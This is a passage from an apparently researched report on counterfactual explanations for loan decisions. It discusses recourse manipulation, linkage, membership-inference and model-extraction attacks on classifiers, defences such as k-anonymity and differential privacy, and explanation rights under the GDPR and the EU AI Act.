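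Ezzeddine and colleagues cite this work as showing that minor changes to data can make recourse up to 20 times harder for marginalized groups. The finding is narrower than that, because the model was trained to deceive and the factor of 20 is how much easier recourse becomes for the favoured group. The table also doesn't show what the same changes would do for majority-Black communities, which may have easy routes to recourse that the lender never reveals.

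Slack and colleagues tested three defences. Starting the search from a randomly altered profile reduced the nudge's advantage to a factor of 1.2. The manipulated model's accuracy also fell to 75%, compared with 81% for an unmanipulated model, so this defence penalises lenders who cheat without affecting honest ones. Letting the search change fewer features and using a smaller model also helped, but the smaller model's accuracy fell from 80% to 72%, a loss that honest lenders would also have to accept.

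The attack assumes that the lender knows which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because regulators often publish their tests. The same trick doesn't work on FACTS, which tries a list of actions instead of searching step by step. However, a lender that knew the list might be able to train a model that looks fair on it. An exact search for each person's nearest counterfactual would be harder to fool, because it would find the nearby counterfactual without the nudge. Exact searches can be slow, but an auditor needs only a random sample of rejected people from each protected group to estimate the gap.

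## Privacy: what individual explanations reveal about other people

A bank writes a local explanation for one applicant, but it trained its classifier on other people's records, and some methods search those records for a counterfactual. The explanation can therefore reveal information about people other than the applicant.

The people in the training data have the most at stake, because they gain nothing from the explanation and usually won't know the bank has sent it. The applicant's privacy is also at risk. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) aims to protect the person who asks for the explanation, whereas most earlier work protects the institution's data or model. The bank wants to keep its classifier secret, but enough explanations can help a competitor build a copy.

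The published table lists the privacy concern as "higher" for local explanations, and other researchers have tried two kinds of attack on them. Explanation linkage uncovers private facts about a person in the training data, while membership inference shows only whether the person is in it.

### When the counterfactual is a real person

A bank can quickly find a counterfactual for a rejected applicant by searching the training data for the most similar person whom the classifier approves. The bank then tells the applicant how that person differs from her. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) point out in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* that the applicant may be able to identify that person, and they call this an explanation linkage attack.

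*Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024) illustrates the attack with ten invented people. A bank rejects Lisa's loan application and tells her she would have got the loan if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more.

| Feature | Lisa | Change in the explanation | Resulting profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 21 | +3 | 24 |
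| Sex | Female | None | Female |
| City | Brussels | Antwerp | Antwerp |
| Salary | $50,000 | +$10,000 | $60,000 |
| Relationship status | Single | None | Single |

The last column is the record of Fiona, the only 24-year-old woman from Antwerp in the data. Lisa now knows Fiona's salary. She also knows that Fiona, like her, is single, because any feature the explanation leaves out, such as relationship status, must be the same for both women.

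The bank had removed Fiona's name, but that wasn't enough to protect her identity. Her age, sex and city are quasi-identifiers, facts that outsiders can often look up and that together may single out one person. Goethals cites an estimate that postal code, sex and date of birth can identify 87% of US citizens.

The attack needs a well-informed attacker. Goethals assumes that Lisa knows the quasi-identifiers of everyone in the training data. If she had only a voter register, she would find many 24-year-old women in Antwerp and couldn't tell whose salary she had learned. The danger is greater when the attacker already knows that a particular person is in the data, for instance because Fiona has mentioned her loan from the same bank.

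To estimate how many people are exposed, Goethals counted those whose quasi-identifiers nobody else in the dataset shares:

| Dataset | People | Facts assumed to be public | Unique | In a group of fewer than ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Age, sex, race, relationship, marital status | 3% | 15% |
| Heart disease | 303 | Age, sex | 5% | 80% |
| Hospital costs | 8,160 | Age group, race, gender, ethnicity, postal code | 6% | 37% |
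| German Credit | 1,000 | Eight facts, including age, job, housing and property | 84% | 100% |

The German Credit figure is high partly because Goethals treats eight facts as public. Few strangers could look up the job, housing and property of a thousand people, but a colleague or former partner might know all of this about one of them. Even the 3% in the Adult data is about 1,500 people.

These percentages describe the whole dataset, but some people in it are more likely than others to appear in an explanation. A rejected applicant's counterfactual has to be someone the classifier approves, and is probably someone close to the decision boundary. A person just above the cutoff could appear in many applicants' explanations, while someone far above it might never appear in any.

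### Copying records or altering the applicant's own

The basic version of NICE and the path-finding method FACE both return real records. Goethals notes that this saves time and produces very plausible counterfactuals, since the suggested profile certainly exists. Returning real records also creates the privacy problem.

Other methods, such as Wachter and colleagues' method and the gradient-based version of DiCE, change the applicant's own profile until the decision flips, so their counterfactuals don't have to match a real person.

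NICE also has versions that fall in between. They find the nearest approved person and copy that person's values into the applicant's profile one at a time, stopping when the decision flips. If a salary of $60,000 is enough to get Lisa approved, her counterfactual is a 21-year-old woman in Brussels who earns $60,000. The salary came from Fiona, but nothing in the profile identifies Fiona. If the decision flips only after the last value has changed, Lisa receives Fiona's whole record.

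Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, measured how often counterfactuals copy training records. They generated counterfactuals with four methods and counted the training records identical to each one. One method was a version of DiCE that uses a k-d tree, a type of search tree, to look up a nearby approved person. ACS Income is a newer and larger version of the Adult data.

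| Average exact matches per counterfactual | COMPAS | Adult | ACS Income | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE with a k-d tree | 3.45 | 1.22 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| NICE | 3.02 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| DiCE with gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A higher number isn't necessarily worse. The COMPAS data has only eight features, so many defendants have identical profiles, and a profile that fits three people doesn't single out any of them. The HELOC figure of 0.81 is more worrying for individuals. Its average and spread are what one would expect if 81% of the counterfactuals matched exactly one person and the rest matched nobody. (Babaei and colleagues say that every counterfactual from this method is a training record, so rounding in the software may account for the rest.)

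NICE produced almost no exact copies on HELOC, probably because the decision usually flips before NICE has copied all 23 features. A partial copy can still reveal private values if the attacker can guess where they came from.

Altering the applicant's own profile doesn't rule out linkage either. Goethals warns that a search for plausible profiles can produce a real person's record, or one that merely looks real. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports that one type of attack on DiCE's counterfactuals often succeeded even after a step meant to make each counterfactual fit at least two people.

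### Testing whether someone is in the data

Membership inference reveals less than linkage, but it can still do harm. Everyone in the COMPAS data is a criminal defendant, so learning that someone is in it reveals that they have faced charges. Learning that someone is in a bank's training data may reveal only that they once applied for a loan.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) developed the first such attacks that use counterfactuals. Their attacker already knows a rejected person's full profile, obtains one counterfactual for it, and measures the distance between the two.

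Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundary away from the people in its training data, so they should need a larger change to cross it than other people would. The simplest attack therefore labels anyone whose distance from the boundary exceeds a fixed threshold as a member of the training data.

A fixed threshold treats everyone alike, although some people would be far from the boundary whether or not the classifier had seen them. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore also consider the likelihood ratio

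Λ = Pr[ c(x, x′) | x is in the training data ] / Pr[ c(x, x′) | x is not in the training data ]

where c(x, x′) is the distance between person x and their counterfactual x′. A large ratio means that the distance is more typical of members than of non-members.

Estimating the top half would mean training a new set of classifiers for every person the attacker wants to test, so Pawelczyk and colleagues estimate only the bottom half:

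1. Draw new datasets from the same population and train a "shadow" classifier on each.
2. Find the person's counterfactual under every shadow classifier and record the distances.
3. Fit a bell curve to the logarithms of those distances.
4. Label the person a member if the distance under the real classifier is unusually large for that curve.

Suppose the shadow distances have a median of 2, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.3. Only 1% of non-members like this person should then have a distance above about 4. If the bank's counterfactual is 4.5 away, the attacker concludes that the person is in the training data.

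The next table shows how well the attack worked with a neural network. The first number is the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. The second is the share of members correctly identified when 1% of non-members are wrongly labeled as members, so random guessing would score 1%. Growing Spheres searches at random around the applicant's profile, while CCHVAE uses a learned model of the data. The diabetes data consists of hospital records.

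| Dataset | Wachter and colleagues | Growing Spheres | CCHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.499 / 1.6% | 0.510 / 1.0% | 0.507 / 1.3% |
| HELOC | 0.583 / 1.4% | 0.503 / 3.7% | 0.679 / 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.505 / 1.1% | 0.505 / 1.6% | No counterfactuals found |

Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the leakage as substantial. That is fair for two of the HELOC results, but most of the others are barely better than guessing. The share of members found matters more than the AUC here, because an attack that identifies a few people with near certainty harms those people even if it fails on everyone else. In the best case, with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack would flag about 51 members for every 10 non-members, so 84% of the people it flagged would be members.

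With CCHVAE, however, members had shorter distances than non-members, so Pawelczyk and colleagues reversed the rule. They suggest that CCHVAE's learned model produces profiles close to the people it trained on, which can outweigh the effect of the boundary moving away from them. A real attacker would have to know in advance which way to apply the rule.

Later attacks deal with this problem. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) sets both the threshold and its direction using people whose membership the attacker already knows. About 30 such people are enough, though 100 work better, and the attacker then needs only one explanation per target and no shadow classifiers. The paper reports success rates of up to 0.95, but that is the best result across several kinds of explanation, including feature-importance scores, so it may not apply to counterfactuals.

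In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) give the attacker both the classifier's outputs and NICE counterfactuals, and use them to train shadow classifiers. Their experiments use brainwave readings and Wi-Fi signals, so we can infer little from them about how exposed loan applicants are.

### An attacker with only a pile of explanations

A bank could block many of these attacks by limiting how often people can query its classifier. Babaei and colleagues therefore ask what an attacker could learn without access to the classifier. Their attacker has collected counterfactuals that the bank issued to many people, perhaps after a leak. The attacker also has a small reference sample from the same population and knows the profiles of the people they want to test.

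Babaei and colleagues trained a classifier on 60% of each dataset and generated counterfactuals for people in a separate 20%. The attacker received up to 10,000 counterfactuals, with fewer on the small datasets, and 500 reference records. They tested the attack on equal numbers of people from inside and outside the training data.

The attacks come from research on synthetic data, artificial records that organisations release in place of real ones. Most of them check whether the released records cluster suspiciously around the target. One measures the target's distance from the released records. Another compares how many of the target's nearest neighbours come from the released pool with how many come from the reference sample. If 15 of the nearest 20 come from the pool, the ratio is 15 to 5, or 3, and a high ratio suggests membership. Babaei and colleagues combined six types of attack, since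 the attacker may not know which suits the bank's method.

Each cell gives the combined attack's AUC, followed by the share of members it found at 1% false positives:

| Dataset | NICE | DiCE with a k-d tree | DiCE with gradients | Wachter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.615 / 1.1% | 0.624 / 1.2% | 0.602 / 1.9% | 0.694 / 2.9% |
| HELOC | 0.515 / 1.9% | 0.534 / 4.7% | 0.491 / 0.9% | 0.495 / 0.9% |
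| Adult | 0.514 / 1.7% | 0.509 / 3.1% | 0.512 / 1.1% | 0.513 / 0.7% |
| ACS Income | 0.511 / 1.5% | 0.510 / 1.7% | 0.505 / 1.8% | 0.513 / 1.3% |

The AUC was clearly above chance only on COMPAS. Babaei and colleagues highlight that their k-d tree method improved on the distance attack by 26% there, but the distance attack scored 0.495 in that test, about the same as guessing.

The comparison may also contain a mistake. The pseudocode by Pawelczyk and colleagues has the labels "member" and "non-member" reversed, and Babaei and colleagues describe the distance attack with the same rule. If they also ran it that way, its correct AUC scores are 1 minus the reported ones. The distance attack would then slightly beat the combined attack for three of the four methods on HELOC, but its best reported score on COMPAS would fall from 0.65 to 0.35.

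### Why the highest score is hard to explain

Babaei and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals resembling the training data are the most vulnerable, and that attacks on methods that alter the applicant's own profile perform about as well as guessing. But the highest attack AUC in their table, 0.694, is for one of those methods, by Wachter and colleagues. The attack on the gradient version of DiCE also reached 0.602 on COMPAS.

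The way they chose the test subjects may explain this. They excluded anyone outside the training data whose profile exactly matched a training record. Many people in COMPAS have identical profiles, so the remaining non-members have unusual profiles, while the members still include many common ones. Members would then appear closer than non-members to almost any group of defendants, even one unrelated to the classifier.

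On COMPAS, the average distance between a person and their counterfactual was only 0.014 with Wachter's method, compared with 0.19 to 0.82 with the other methods. The attacker's pool from Wachter's method therefore contained near-copies of rejected people's profiles, and the researchers had used none of those people for training. The attack may have mostly separated common profiles from rare ones. Babaei and colleagues could check this by giving the attacker a pool of ordinary defendants from outside the training data and seeing whether the score stays near 0.69.

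The same small distance poses a different privacy risk. Because the method treats every feature as a continuous number, a tiny fractional change can flip the decision, and rounding the values might often restore the applicant's real record. Anyone who obtained that pool could therefore learn a lot about the applicants themselves.

### Where the warning holds

Babaei and colleagues warn developers to take care when releasing counterfactuals, and add that a failed attack doesn't prove that people's data is safe. Their appendix gives a good example. A simple attack that looks for the closest released record did much better on the k-d tree method than the combined attack:

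| Members found at 1% false positives | Combined attack | Closest-record attack |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.2% | 22.6% |
| HELOC | 4.7% | 14.8% |
| Adult | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| ACS Income | 1.7% | 4.8% |

This method returns training records, so the attacker can check whether the target's profile is in the pool. The combined attack dilutes that evidence with weaker signals. The COMPAS figure is probably too high, because the test excluded the people outside the data who would have caused false matches. The HELOC figure is more reliable, since few people in that dataset seem to have identical profiles. The AUC on HELOC was only 0.546, so a bank that checked only the AUC would think the attack was harmless.

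The warning is therefore well supported for methods that return real records, but the evidence from these four datasets is weak for methods that alter the applicant's profile. Results could differ with larger models and richer data.

Pawelczyk and colleagues studied those two factors with artificial data. With logistic regression, the distances for members and non-members moved further apart as the number of features rose from 100 to 7,000. With neural networks, using a bigger network made the attack much more successful when there were 150 features, but not when there were 50. Their real datasets all had fewer than 50 features, so a lender that feeds thousands of details about each customer's transactions into a large network could expose people much more than the results on those datasets suggest.

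Small datasets may also increase the risk, because a classifier can fit each person in them more closely. Babaei and colleagues found that 500 to 1,000 counterfactuals were enough for their best results on COMPAS and HELOC, and a bank with 5,000 rejected applicants could easily issue that many. They recommend 5,000 to 10,000 for the two larger datasets, but the number hardly mattered there because the attack performed so close to chance.

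Restricting which features can change had no consistent effect. When Babaei and colleagues let DiCE change only numeric features, the AUC fell from about 0.62 to 0.59 on COMPAS with one group of settings and rose from 0.50 to 0.52 on ACS Income with another.

The risk also depends on what the attacker knows beforehand. These tests use equal numbers of members and non-members, which suits an attacker who already has good reason to suspect that someone is in the training data. Suppose an attacker instead screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the training data. Even the best distance attack on HELOC would correctly flag about 51 of the 1,000 and wrongly flag 990 other people, so only about one in 20 flags would be correct.

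## Privacy: whether shared explanations are safer, and what protection costs

The published table rates the privacy concern as "minimal" for both global and group-wise explanations, and there is a sensible argument for this. A bank with five thousand rejected applicants could send each one a local explanation or publish four shared actions, which would give an attacker far less to study. Each shared action also depends on many people, so no individual should affect it much.

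The second part of the argument fails even for the four rejected applicants. Their lender approves anyone with at least 6 points of income or 6 of savings, and it gave C and D the shared action "savings +3". C has 5 points of savings and needs only one more, so the action is +3 because of D. Anyone who knows the threshold and that the lender picks the smallest action that works for the whole group can work out that someone in the group has 3 points of savings.

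C can learn even more if she knows that D is the only other member. What she learns depends on the form of the explanation:

| What the lender publishes | What C learns about D's savings |
|---|---|
| "Savings +3" | Exactly 3 |
| "Savings +2 on average" | Exactly 3, because the two changes add up to 4 and C needs 1 |
| "Raise savings" | Below 6, which D's rejection already showed |
| "Reach 6 points of savings" | Below 6, which D's rejection already showed |

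A bigger group would make the average safer, but it wouldn't hide the person whose needs determine a fixed action. If D's group had 499 other members who each needed at most 2 points, the lender would still have to publish "savings +3" to cover D. *Unifying Perspectives* notes that a single fixed shift "strictly depends on the farthest observation", but gives this as a reason to scale the shift and doesn't connect it with privacy.

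D's data leaks here because she applied to the lender, whether or not it trained its classifier on her record. The membership-inference experiments measured a different risk, the one faced by people whose records are in the training data.

### Small groups, real records and repeated releases

A group-wise method can also put someone in a group of one. The method in *Unifying Perspectives* starts with one direction per person and sets no minimum group size. If D ends up alone, the lender in effect publishes her local explanation. A readable rule can make this worse by describing her. "Applicants with an income below 2 should save 3 more" reveals D's savings and also that her income is below 2, which could help someone identify her.

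Some methods use real people as shared targets. *FACEGroup*, for example, picks them from the approved people in the data. In the earlier linkage example, only Lisa learned Fiona's salary, but if Fiona's record were a shared target, everyone in the group would receive it. Babaei and colleagues suggest giving out a typical profile for each class as a defence, which would leave attackers fewer counterfactuals to collect. This helps only if the bank invents the profile or blends many people's records.

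Repeated releases can also reveal an individual's data. If the lender publishes "savings +1" when C is the only member of the group and "savings +3" after D joins, anyone who sees both versions learns D's savings. Averages have the same weakness, even in large groups. If 50 members need 1.5 points on average and the average rises to 1.53 when one person joins, the total has gone from 75 to about 78, so the newcomer needs about 3 points.

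### What would make the claim true

A minimum group size makes it harder to guess whom an action describes. The lender also has to stop extreme cases from setting the action. It could choose an action that works for 95% of the group, but this leaves some people without a working action. It could also round every action up to a multiple of 5 points, but D would then have to save 2 points more than she needs.

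Neither rule fully prevents someone from comparing releases. Differential privacy does limit this, because it restricts how much any one record can change what the lender releases. Let d and d′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. A randomized method M satisfies differential privacy at level ε if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S]

With ε = 1, replacing D's record with someone else's makes any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

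The usual way to achieve differential privacy is to add random noise in proportion to the largest change that one record could cause. Suppose approval requires 6 points of savings and rejected applicants have between 0 and 5, so they need between 1 and 6 more. Replacing one person can shift the average increase needed in a group of n by at most 5/n. With ε = 1, the typical noise is 2.5 points in a group of two but only 0.01 in a group of 500. An increase that works for everyone must match the largest one needed, which is much harder to protect. Replacing one person can shift it by 5 points in a group of any size, so a larger group doesn't reduce the noise.

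Differential privacy also makes precise the argument that releasing fewer explanations is safer. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) presents a method called StEP that computes directions of change from the dataset, and shows that adding noise can make a direction differentially private. Privacy loss, measured by ε, adds up across releases, so k directions have k times the total ε of one. At ε = 0.5 each, four directions that draw on the same records have a total ε of 2, while five thousand local explanations would have a total of 2,500, which is too high to give any meaningful guarantee. The paper warns that clustering people first may break the guarantee, since the clustering itself may not be private.

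The table's "minimal" could therefore be right for explanations that meet these conditions, but none of the global or group-wise methods compared so far has such a guarantee.

### No direct attack, but a warning from a related one

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, with a cutoff of August 2026. Eight used counterfactuals, all local. None attacked a global or group-wise counterfactual explanation, and no such attack seems to have been published elsewhere, so the "minimal" rating is untested.

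The closest evidence concerns global surrogates, simple models that imitate a whole classifier. Naretto and Giannotti (2022), in *Evaluating the privacy exposure of interpretable global explainers*, ran membership inference on surrogates built from decision trees and found that the surrogates exposed people more than the original classifiers did.

*Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers* (Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti, 2025) extended the comparison to local explanations. Its REVEAL framework trains one attack on the classifier and another on the explainer, then runs both on the same people. If the attack trained on the explainer does better, the explainer has increased the privacy risk. The global explainer, TREPAN, fits a single tree to the classifier's predictions on an enlarged version of the training data. The local explainer, LORE, fits trees to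 synthetic cases similar to one person's and extracts rules from those trees, including counterfactual rules.

The global explainers were significantly riskier than the local ones, the opposite of the table's ratings. One likely reason is that TREPAN's tree is built partly on real records, while LORE's trees use invented ones. The result doesn't apply directly to a short list of actions, because a surrogate gives an answer for every possible profile, which gives an attacker much more information. It is most relevant to T-CREx, which also extracts its shared rules from trees that imitate the classifier.

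### Copying the classifier

Model extraction threatens the bank more than the people in its data. An attacker submits many profiles, records the answers and trains a copy of the classifier on them. The copy can then help with other attacks, including membership inference.

An attacker can copy a model without explanations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) traces research on this back to Tramèr and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that many commercial prediction services revealed enough, for instance through confidence scores, to let people copy common types of model efficiently. But a counterfactual is more useful to an attacker than a plain "reject" because it shows where the model's decision boundary is.

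Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom 2 × income + savings is at least 10. An applicant with 1 point of income and 3 of savings asks for the nearest approved profile, measured in a straight line, and receives "income +2, savings +1". The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the applicant can infer from the 2-to-1 change that income counts twice as much as savings. The new profile, (3, 4), lies on the boundary, so the threshold is 2 × 3 + 4 = 10, and the applicant has learned the whole rule from one explanation.

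*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) studies this kind of attack for linear classifiers with any number of features. A single counterfactual is enough to extract the model when the distance is smooth, such as straight-line distance. A distance that adds up absolute changes, like the one Wachter and colleagues suggest, reveals less. It would give this applicant "income +2.5", which reveals one point on the boundary but not its slope, so the attacker would need a second point to draw the line.

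More complex classifiers take more queries to copy. Oksuz and colleagues describe an early attack by Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs in 2020, which trained a copy on profiles and their counterfactuals. With 1,000 queries on the Adult data, the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time, although the attacker knew only each feature's separate distribution. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most people in the data have low incomes, so a copy that always predicted "low" would also agree quite often. The attack worked even better when the service returned several varied counterfactuals, which also help applicants most.

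An attacker's copy of a model may misplace the decision boundary because counterfactuals lie close to it while the rejected profiles may be far away. Suppose a lender rejects an income of 2 and suggests 6. A copy trained on those two points might put the cutoff at 4. In DualCF, which Wang, Qian and Miao introduced in 2022, the attacker also requests a counterfactual for 6. The nearest rejected income is 5, so the attacker knows the cutoff is between 5 and 6. In 2024, Dissanayake and Dutta addressed the same problem by training the copy to treat counterfactuals as points near the boundary. They also used the geometry of flat-sided shapes to estimate how many counterfactuals an attacker needs.

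More recent attacks can recover some classifiers exactly. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Khouna and colleagues (2025) reconstructed decision trees and random forests from counterfactuals, often with far fewer queries than an earlier method. The attack assumes that each counterfactual is the best one in its neighbourhood, so counterfactuals from a random search like DiCE's should be harder to exploit.

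### Protecting people or protecting the model

A global explanation can reveal more about a classifier than many local ones. The first lender's four local explanations were "income +1", "income +2", "savings +1" and "savings +3". They fit both its real rule and a rule that requires a total of 7 points, but only the second rule would approve someone with 4 points of each. If the lender instead publishes "reach 6 points of income or 6 points of savings" as the only routes to approval, it reveals its entire rule.

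That line reveals nothing about the four applicants, because it would be the same whoever had applied. "Savings +3" hides the threshold from outsiders, but anyone who knows the threshold can use it to work out D's savings. If a lender publishes both, everyone can do this. The safest form for applicants can therefore be the worst one for a bank that regards its rule as a trade secret.

Real rule lists usually reveal less than this. The Fast AReS rules, for example, worked for only 28% of rejected HELOC applicants at best, so they leave most of the boundary unknown. Nobody seems to have measured how well an attacker could copy a classifier from a global list compared with thousands of local explanations. The bank also has less control over a published list, since it can stop answering queries but can't take the list back.

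### Making explanations less precise

A counterfactual is k-anonymous if the details in it that could identify someone match at least k people in the data. Instead of describing a 24-year-old woman from Antwerp, the bank might describe a woman in her twenties from Flanders. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens proposed this defence along with the linkage attack, and found that making the explanations k-anonymous preserved their quality better than making the whole dataset k-anonymous.

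The main drawback is that a range may include values that don't work. If the bank suggests a salary of $50,000 to $70,000 but requires $60,000, applicants in the lower half of the range will be rejected again. Goethals and colleagues therefore measure what share of the profiles within an explanation would get the desired decision. In the loan study described earlier, applicants understood ranges well, but the classifier approved every profile within those ranges.

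K-anonymity also doesn't hide a fact that the whole group shares. If all the women who match the description earn $60,000, Lisa still learns Fiona's salary.

### Differentially private training and recourse

A bank can add noise while training its classifier. Any explanation it then computes from the classifier alone has the same guarantee, because further calculation can't undo differential privacy. Huang, Swoopes and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models*, tested this with logistic regression and 5,000 training records. The table shows accuracy on new cases:

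| Dataset | No protection | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 85% | 56% | 53% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 94% | 50% | 48% |

The loss of accuracy on HELOC is severe, since about half the applicants are in each class, so guessing would score about 50%. The loss may be somewhat overstated, because other experiments on this data reached only 72% to 75% without privacy protection. A bank with far more records would also need less noise for the same ε. But a classifier this inaccurate can't give useful explanations, even if they are private.

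The second method, Laplace Recourse, adds noise to an applicant's estimated probability of approval, limits the result to between 0 and 1, and uses it to calculate how much the applicant's features must change. Because the method doesn't alter the classifier, accuracy stays the same. In most tests, the attacks did about as well as guessing.

But the noise makes the advice less reliable. Suppose an applicant has a 30% estimated chance of approval and needs 50%. With ε = 1, the noise pushes her probability above 50% about 41% of the time, and the recommended change then moves her away from approval. Another 37% of the time, the probability falls to 0, and the recommended change is infinite unless the software caps it. In tests on artificial data with 100 features, Huang and colleagues found that the distances became more accurate as ε rose to 5, 10 and 20. But at ε = 10, one person's record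 could make a result 22,000 times as likely, so the privacy guarantee is very weak.

The method's privacy proof also doesn't cover the finished explanation. It covers the noisy probability, but the last step multiplies the result by the classifier's original weights, which come from the private records without any noise. The suggested change points in exactly the same direction as those weights or the opposite one, which helps anyone trying to copy the classifier.

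PrivRecourse suits group-wise explanations better. It divides the data into clusters with a differentially private algorithm, builds a network from the cluster centres, and looks for a realistic path through the network for each applicant. In tests on financial data, it found such paths. The centres aren't anyone's actual record, and the clustering is also private, which *Simple Steps to Success* couldn't guarantee. A bank could also use the centres as shared targets.

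Differential privacy protects only the people whose records the guarantee covers. If a bank trains its classifier privately but then computes the shared explanation "savings +3" from the exact records of rejected applicants, those applicants are no safer than before. The bank needs to protect that calculation as well.

Private training isn't designed to prevent model extraction, so an attacker can copy a private classifier like any other. Adding noise to the explanations can help. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment in which differentially private counterfactuals reduced a copy's accuracy, bringing it closer to that of a copy trained without counterfactuals. Ezzeddine and colleagues combine differential privacy with active learning, which exposes fewer people by training the classifier on selected, informative records. They find that a bank still has to trade privacy against accuracy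 and explanation quality.

### Asking without revealing a profile

An applicant may want an explanation without giving her full profile to the bank or to a website that offers explanations. *What If, But Privately* (2025) builds on private information retrieval, which lets someone fetch a record from a database without revealing which one.

A simple version uses two servers that hold the same records and don't communicate. Suppose Lisa wants record 3 out of four. She picks a random set, say records 1 and 4, and asks the first server for their total. She then asks the second server for the total of records 1, 3 and 4, and subtracts the first total from the second to get record 3. Each server sees a random set, so neither can tell which record she wanted. Finding a counterfactual takes more work, because Lisa first has to learn which approved profile is closest to hers.

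This protects Lisa but not Fiona, whose record Lisa still receives. A published menu of actions gives applicants similar protection without special technology, because they can read it without sending the bank anything. This privacy advantage of shared explanations is missing from the table.

### Query limits and pooled explanations

A bank can limit how many explanations each person may request, which slows down an attacker who needs thousands of them but does not stop an attack that needs only one. Oksuz and colleagues also point out that an attacker can spread queries over many false identities, and that an attack with few queries can look like ordinary use.

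People can also get around the limit without breaking any rules. If the bank allows three explanations per person, 334 applicants who share theirs on a forum have collected more than 1,000, about as many as the attack on the Adult data used. Even if they only want to compare advice, anyone who can read the forum can use the collection. The attack by Babaei and colleagues used such a collection instead of queries, with little success outside COMPAS. To protect against pooling, a bank would have to limit the total information it releases to everyone, which could mean refusing explanations to later applicants once earlier ones had used up the limit.

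Shared explanations generally reveal much less about the classifier than local ones. If five thousand applicants receive the same four actions, pooling their explanations yields only those four. This advantage disappears if the bank also tells each applicant how far to go along a shared direction. Someone who knows an applicant's profile, the direction and the distance can calculate a point on the decision boundary, so five thousand of these explanations could reveal as much about the classifier as five thousand local ones.

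## What the law requires at each level

In the European Union, a refused applicant can ask how a classifier reached its decision, and in the United States she has a right to the main reasons for the refusal. Both rights concern one person's case, while other legal duties, such as testing for discrimination, concern everyone the classifier affects.

### Meaningful information under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may still make them if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person consents. Article 15(1)(h) then lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

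These rules can apply to a credit agency even when another firm makes the final decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the EU's highest court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the other firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

The main ruling on what the explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested very good credit.

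An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive much more, including the mathematical formula and the value the company had assigned her for each factor. The Court of Justice held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. But she must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used.

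The judgment then comes close to recommending counterfactuals. Under it, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have changed the result. This doesn't oblige firms to provide counterfactuals, and the national court still decides whether one is enough. An applicant given a counterfactual that mentions only income, for example, doesn't learn that the bank also used her employment history.

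Methods such as T-CREx could also fail to meet the "actually applied" requirement, because they take their rules from a simple model that imitates the classifier. If the two models disagree about an applicant, the explanation describes a procedure that the bank didn't use.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell CK anything more. Austrian law supported this kind of argument, because it generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a business secret.

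The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected such a general exclusion. A firm that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see. The firm shouldn't withhold all information on grounds of secrecy.

The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. The Vienna expert had also wanted CK to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company had used the same rule throughout. Under the judgment, if the company thought such data were protected, it would have to give them to the authority or court first.

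This matters for local explanations that copy a real customer's record, as in the case of Lisa and Fiona. The Court says firms should, where possible, provide information in ways that don't infringe other people's rights. A bank that can find a counterfactual by altering the applicant's own profile would therefore struggle to justify sending her someone else's. The judgment doesn't discuss the risk that many individually harmless explanations could together reveal the classifier.

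### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a European Commission page with the current text, sets out these conditions:

- A firm or public body made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. Systems for critical infrastructure are an exception.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
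- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III includes systems used in employment, education and law enforcement. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, notes that it also covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness.

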